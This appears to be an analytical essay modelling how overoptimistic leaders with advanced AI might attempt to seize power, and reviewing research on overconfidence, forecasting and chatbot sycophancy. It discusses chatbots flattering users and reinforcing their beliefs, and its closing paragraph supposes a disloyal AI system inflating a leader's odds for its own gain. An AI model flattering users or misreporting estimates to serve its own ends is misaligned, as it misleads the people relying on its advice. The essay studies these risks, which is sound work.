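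By Condorcet's jury theorem, a group's average judgment tends to improve as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with the group's highest judgment, which gets worse. Suppose five leaders put the chance of success at 60%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. Averaging their log-odds gives 23%, but the leader who believes 60% doesn't need the others' agreement to act.

The model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, and that the action is worth the same whoever takes it. Most would-be dictators would not fit these assumptions, because they would personally benefit from a successful seizure. A leader who sincerely believed that the world would be better off under his rule, or that he had to act before a worse rival did, would fit them better.

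The same arithmetic applies to selfish leaders, but the remedies may not work for them. One remedy is for each person to ask what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it more harshly than he did. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a lone decision maker could act on any estimate above zero, but each of two people should act only if his estimate is at least 0.54, and each of four only if it is at least 1. A selfish leader has reason to make this adjustment, because an attempt based on an inflated estimate would hurt him too. But he can learn little about the odds from other leaders' inaction, since they may simply not want to rule.

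Another remedy is to defer to laws or to a majority vote. This would restrain a well-meaning leader who accepted that he might be wrong, but not someone who wants to rule by force, because he has already decided to break the law.

Some critics think the curse does more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made extra unilateral action useful. Ellsberg exposed a government to public judgment, whereas a seizure of power would remove the public's ability to judge its rulers, so the critics' best cases offer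 little defence of it. But pressure matters here too, because law, fear and conscience discourage seizures of power much more strongly than they discourage importing rabbits, and may outweigh the curse.

### Five leaders and a one-in-five chance

Suppose five leaders could each attempt to seize power with a true 20% chance of success, and each has a break-even probability of 50%. All five should refrain. A 20% chance has log-odds of −1.39 and a 50% chance has log-odds of 0, so a leader goes ahead only if he overestimates his log-odds by more than 1.39.

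Suppose the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About two-thirds of estimates then fall between 8% and 40%. Each leader has about an 8% chance of an error above 1.39, so the chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 35%. A leader who goes ahead typically believes his chance is about 60%.

Now suppose that every leader also overestimates the odds by a factor of two, so that a typical estimate is 33% instead of 20%. The chance that a given leader goes ahead rises to about 24%, and the chance that at least one of five does rises to about 75%.

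| Leaders who would act at 50% | Accurate on average | All double the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 24% |
| 2 | 16% | 43% |
| 5 | 35% | 75% |
| 10 | 58% | 94% |

Larger random errors can do as much damage as bias. If the leaders are accurate on average but the standard deviation of their errors is 2, the chances are again 24% for one leader and 75% for five. Nobody has measured how widely such estimates would vary, but the missile programmes and chemical plants suggest that errors grow as ventures become more novel.

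The table assumes that the leaders' errors are independent, which is unlikely. The leaders read the same research, hire from the same pool of people and may share a mistaken belief about how capable or loyal their systems are. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 35% to about 25% when they are accurate on average, and from 75% to about 56% when they all double the odds. With perfect correlation, the chance is the same as for a single leader. But shared errors make simultaneous attempts more likely. When at least one of five leaders who are accurate on average goes ahead, the average number who do is 1.2 if their errors are independent and 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5.

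Leaders who do not want to rule by force would not attempt it, so if only one of the five wants power, the first row gives the relevant figures. Among those who do want it, a stronger desire lowers the break-even probability. With a threshold of 35%, a single leader whose estimates are accurate on average goes ahead 22% of the time instead of 8%, so the person who acts will tend to be unusually ambitious as well as unusually optimistic.

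The leaders' true chances may also differ. If one leader has far better systems than the others, his high estimate may be partly right. Suppose the true chances vary around 20% by as much as the errors do, both with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Those who go ahead then typically believe they have about a 68% chance but really have about 42%. They are still too optimistic, but by much less than in the original example.

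Time gives each leader more opportunities to make a mistake. If a leader reconsidered every year and made an independent error each time, he would have a 58% chance of going ahead at some point in ten years, and at least one of five such leaders would almost certainly do so. But real errors tend to last. A leader who underrates public resistance this year will probably underrate it next year too, and if his error never changes, reconsidering for ten years is no more dangerous than deciding once.

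Lasting errors cause a different problem if the true chance of success is rising, for example because the leaders' AI is improving. Capozza's plotters wait until their prospects justify the risk. Among five such leaders, the most optimistic acts first, and he typically overstates his odds by a factor of about 3.2. If each leader waits for a 50% chance, he acts when his true chance is only 24%, while an accurate leader would wait until it reached 50%.

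### Who can stop an optimist?

Earlier plotters needed other people, who could judge the odds for themselves. Suppose that a leader needs one other person's agreement to proceed, and that this person has the same break-even probability and makes the same kind of errors, independently of the leader's. The leader then goes ahead only if both of them are optimistic enough. The table shows the chance that at least one of the five leaders goes ahead. In the right-hand column, the people they ask also overestimate the odds by a factor of two.

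| People who must agree | Accurate on average | All double the true odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 75% |
| One | 3% | 26% |
| Two | 0.3% | 7% |

A check by two independent people does more to prevent an attempt than removing the leaders' bias. But the people a leader asks may not be independent, because he is trying to persuade them. In *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) found in three studies that overconfident people gained higher status in their groups, over both short and longer periods. Those studies included experiments as well as groups in natural settings, so the link is unlikely to be only the result of high-status people becoming overconfident. In a fourth study, they traced the effect to how overconfident people behave.

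*When overconfidence is revealed to others*, a follow-up study, notes that in the earlier work other people were unlikely to discover the overconfident person's true ability. That limits how well the earlier work applies to an ordinary workplace, where colleagues eventually see results, but it fits a seizure attempt rather well, because potential supporters could not check the leader's record at something he had never done.

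A leader's influence could make an adviser much more likely to agree. When a leader whose estimates are accurate on average wants to go ahead, an independent adviser with the same threshold agrees 8% of the time. An adviser who averages the leader's log-odds with his own agrees 19% of the time, and one who adopts the leader's estimate always agrees. But having status in a group differs from being able to talk someone into a crime, and Anderson and colleagues did not study people who faced prison if the confident person was wrong.

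A leader can also keep asking people for support until somebody says yes. If he needs one supporter and approaches ten people who decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 58%, so his followers are also selected for optimism. But everyone who refuses has learned of the plan. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can spoil an action. Here that benefits the public, because the most pessimistic person who knows of the plan can stop it by exposing it. If ten people know and each has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 65%.

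Both protections depend on how many people the leader needs. If AI could replace human supporters, as Forethought argues, he might have to confide in only two people instead of ten. If each person still had a 10% chance of exposing the plan, the overall chance of exposure would fall from 65% to 19%. If he needed nobody's agreement, the first row of the table would apply.

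## Can data, advisers or AI systems correct the estimate?

A leader who confides in nobody gets no advice from people who might have stopped him. He could still check his estimate against the record of similar attempts or ask an AI system for its opinion. Researchers have tried versions of both methods on founders and volunteers.

### What founders do with the record

Hyytinen and colleagues found that founders who could put a figure on the survival of a typical venture were less overoptimistic than those who could not. But showing founders such figures may not help. *Biased Calibration* (Blaseg and Schwienbacher, 2024) followed 971 crowdfunding entrepreneurs through much of their planning, during which they saw how comparable projects had turned out. Their overplacement increased. They used the figures to set themselves further apart from the group rather than to assess themselves honestly.

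This does not prove that the figures raised anyone's estimate of their own chances. Suppose a founder gives her own project a 70% chance and similar projects 60%, then learns that only 40% of similar projects succeed. If she lowers her own figure to 65% and theirs to 40%, her overplacement grows from 10 points to 25, although her own estimate has become more realistic. A leader's decision depends on his own estimate, so the harm may be smaller than the result suggests. But a leader who learned that half of all coups fail could still decide that the plotters were incompetent and keep his own estimate unchanged.

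People may find it harder to see themselves as exceptions to their own record. Yang and colleagues, who found that Utah entrepreneurs overestimated their revenue growth, randomly assigned the firms to three groups and surveyed them monthly for 13 months.

| Group | What its members did each month | Overestimation, compared with the first group | Overprecision, compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|---|
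| Control | Recalled how wrong their last forecast had been | – | – |
| Reminder | Saw how wrong their last forecast had been | No clear change | Slightly lower, perhaps by chance |
| Programme | Saw the error, then wrote down theories about their business, plans and tests | About 2.3 points higher | About 15% lower |

The typical founder in the control group remembered making no error, although the typical forecast had been 5 points too high, and those who remembered smaller errors overestimated more. Yet reminding founders of their errors did not make their forecasts less optimistic. Yang and colleagues think the founders found another excuse. They looked for founders who blamed outside events for a shortfall in a month when the typical firm in their industry had beaten its forecast. Among founders who were shown their errors, those who did this were also more overoptimistic, but the control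 group showed no such link. The explanation is plausible but rests on few cases, since only about 3% of the control group's answers met this strict definition.

Members of the third group also wrote down a belief that others in their industry did not share, two plans for acting on it, and what would have to be true for each plan to work. A month later they reported any tests they had run. They became less overprecise, apparently because listing the conditions reminded them how much could go wrong. But they also became more optimistic, possibly because dwelling on an unusual belief strengthened their faith in it. The added optimism faded over the year.

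Yang and colleagues conclude that the testing itself reduced overestimation, but their evidence is doubtful. They scored founders on how much they wrote about tests minus how much they wrote about theories, and used random assignment to the programme to estimate the effect of this score. Most of the programme asked for theories, so its members probably scored lower than the control group, who wrote nothing. Because the programme raised overestimation, the method would then show higher scores lowering it, whatever effect the tests had. The estimates are consistent with this. Writing more overall raised overestimation by 1.3 points and cut overprecision by 1.9, while writing more about tests than theories cut overestimation by 2.25 points and raised overprecision by 3.34, which is almost the same ratio.

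Paying for accuracy may work better than reminders. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier version of Bloom and colleagues' study found that founders became less biased when accurate forecasts could earn them more, up to $400. A leader considering a seizure of power has far more at stake, but nobody would pay him for an accurate forecast that led him not to attempt it.

### Reference classes and premortems

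Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, sets out three steps:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough for a fair comparison.
2. Work out how the results of those projects were spread.
3. Place the new project within that spread, moving the best guess towards the class average and widening the range around it.

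Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data cost 44.7% more than forecast on average. A planner who estimates £200 million for a new line, and has no evidence that he forecasts better than other planners, should expect to pay about £289 million.

The British transport department and Treasury decided in 2004 to use the method for large transport projects, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Flyvbjerg's evidence that it was more accurate came mainly from psychology, because none of the several hundred transport forecasts he had reviewed used it. In one experiment, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of the others in their subject, when the average should be about 50%. Students who were first prompted to take the outside view, by answering questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings about a fifth lower but were still far too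 optimistic.

People can also hear the figures and ignore them. Kahneman's textbook team did, even though its own expert had rated the team slightly below average in resources and potential.

In a premortem, the people involved in a plan work from its details, imagining that it has already failed and each explaining why. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended this to bring out problems early. Yang and colleagues included a version in their programme, asking founders to imagine missing next month's goal and give the most likely reason. They found no significant effect on overestimation or overprecision. This is a weak test because each founder answered alone on a survey form, and the analysis used the same doubtful method as the result for testing.

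A leader with a secret plan could use these methods only in private. Counts of past coups are public, so he could calculate the odds himself, but he would also choose the reference class. He could pick self-coups, which succeed more often than ordinary coups, or decide that no class fits, as planners who think their projects are unique are inclined to do. Flyvbjerg accepts that new technologies make a reference class harder to choose, and that the outside view can fail to predict unprecedented results. A leader with advanced AI would surely claim that exception, and his secrecy would prevent the kind of challenge that a finance department or an outside reviewer can make in an ordinary project.

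A proper premortem needs several people who know the plan, and any of them could expose it. Those the founder had persuaded to join might also struggle to imagine failure.

### How well AI systems forecast

An AI system can gather base rates and look for weaknesses in a plan. If the leader controls the system, the conversation stays private, so the leader apparently avoids the risk of telling anyone.

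The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on some kinds of question. In February, Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments, announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth, with humans third and fourth.

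In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, describes the tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. He also notes that the systems are sometimes too confident. He thinks their great advantage is that they can do a week of his research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. Human planners who take an inside view tend to skip this work.

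The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives an example of an AI forecasting system assessing an ambitious plan, a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Within five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance that the American rate of colds would halve by 2040, because several demanding conditions would all have to hold. But nobody can tell before 2040 whether that was a good estimate.

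A leader would need to answer a conditional question, "if I try, will I succeed?" Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post said the systems had probably improved but still trailed the top human forecasters on such questions. Companies also improve their systems by repeatedly testing them on past events, with only the information available at the time, and correcting their mistakes. They could not do this for seizure attempts with advanced AI, because there are no past cases.

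### What flattery does to confidence

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. This happens partly because chatbots are trained on human ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their views.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Everyone began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule and said how sure they were. A chatbot then showed them another set that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The table shows the results for four versions of the chatbot.

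| How the chatbot chose new examples | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions had almost the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Its users became more confident, and very few found the rule. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may slightly exaggerate the differences, but the gaps in confidence are very large.

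People could make this mistake without being biased. Suppose a participant thinks the rule is equally likely to be "numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers", and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12. The first rule would always produce a set like this, and suppose the second would do so one time in four. If she treats the sets as random examples of the rule, her confidence in the first rule should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125) = 80%, and after a second such set to 94%. Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot chose the sets to match her guess, so they are no evidence for it. A leader who asked an AI why his plan would work and received five good reasons would be in the same position if the system could have given five equally good reasons against it.

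Sycophancy may also change how people judge themselves. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments by Steve Rathje and others in which short conversations with a flattering AI made people surer of their opinions and more likely to rate themselves as more intelligent than average. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total, one about hypothetical disputes and one about disputes from the participants' own lives. Sycophantic responses left people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make peace than non-sycophantic ones did. An AI that excused a leader's conduct could weaken his scruples, and he would then be willing to attempt a seizure of power with a smaller chance of success.

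Founders may invite this kind of agreement. Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, reviewed 112 articles and concluded that AI can make entrepreneurs overconfident. In one study they cite, founders' beliefs about their ideas shaped how they used the AI, and its responses then reinforced those beliefs. For example, a founder who asks why her sleep app will succeed may get a list of its strengths with no mention of its weaknesses. Lu and colleagues also suggest that AI can improve people's work without improving their ability to judge it, which can lead them to overrate their own skill. Much of this evidence comes from people who were not founders. The review also cites contrary evidence, including a study in which AI ratings of business plans tended to agree with those of experienced investors.

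The largest experiment had more reassuring results. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions alone and others after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for people's leanings than against them.

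The chatbot still drew people away from their first leanings. Talking to it narrowed the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen. The chatbot also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When its instructions made it more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but it didn't push people towards their first leanings compared with deciding alone. Confidence rose in every kind of task, including those without a right answer, where nobody could check whether it was justified.

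### Which effect would win?

No study examines a leader who asks an AI whether to seize power. Forecasting tournaments use neutral questions and systems built for accuracy. The sycophancy experiments lasted minutes, and participants had almost nothing to lose from a bad decision.

The two main experiments probably produced different results because their chatbots could offer different kinds of help. In the number game, the chatbot could help only by choosing examples, so a biased choice left people with nothing useful. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the chatbot could often provide information that participants lacked, such as how to work out a probability, and this helped them more than the flattery hurt them. A leader could learn a good deal about past coups from an AI, but very little about how people would respond to an unprecedented attempt, so flattery would matter most on the questions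 where the leader most needed correcting.

Flattery could also leave the leader's decision unchanged even if the advice lowered his estimate. Suppose he puts his chance of success at 60%, and the AI's honest estimate would be 10%. A flattering AI instead gives a figure between the two, which he averages with his own, weighting them equally. All the averages in the table use log-odds.

| How far the AI moves towards his view | Figure it gives him | His new estimate |
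|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10% | 29% |
| A quarter of the way | 18% | 36% |
| Half of the way | 29% | 44% |
| Three-quarters of the way | 44% | 52% |

With a break-even probability of 35%, honest advice stops him, but an AI that moves only a quarter of the way towards his view leaves his estimate just above 35%. His estimate falls in every row, much as Conlon and Schwardmann's participants moved away from their leanings, but he still goes ahead in three of the four. He may feel surer than before because he has taken advice. If the answers depend on how he words the question, he can keep rewording it until he gets a figure he likes.

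A leader who wanted the truth could reduce the problem by describing the plan as somebody else's and not hinting at the answer he hoped for. The head of an AI company could also order a blunter system than the ones it sells. It is unclear whether he would want one, since Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, but those in Rathje's experiments rated sycophantic responses as better. Accurate advice would not always protect the public, because a leader who had underestimated good chances of success might go ahead after learning the true odds.

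A founder who asked an AI system for an estimate would also be asking it to judge its own abilities and loyalty. A disloyal system that stood to gain from an attempt would have a reason to give him a high estimate, and a loyal one with a habit of pleasing him might do the same.
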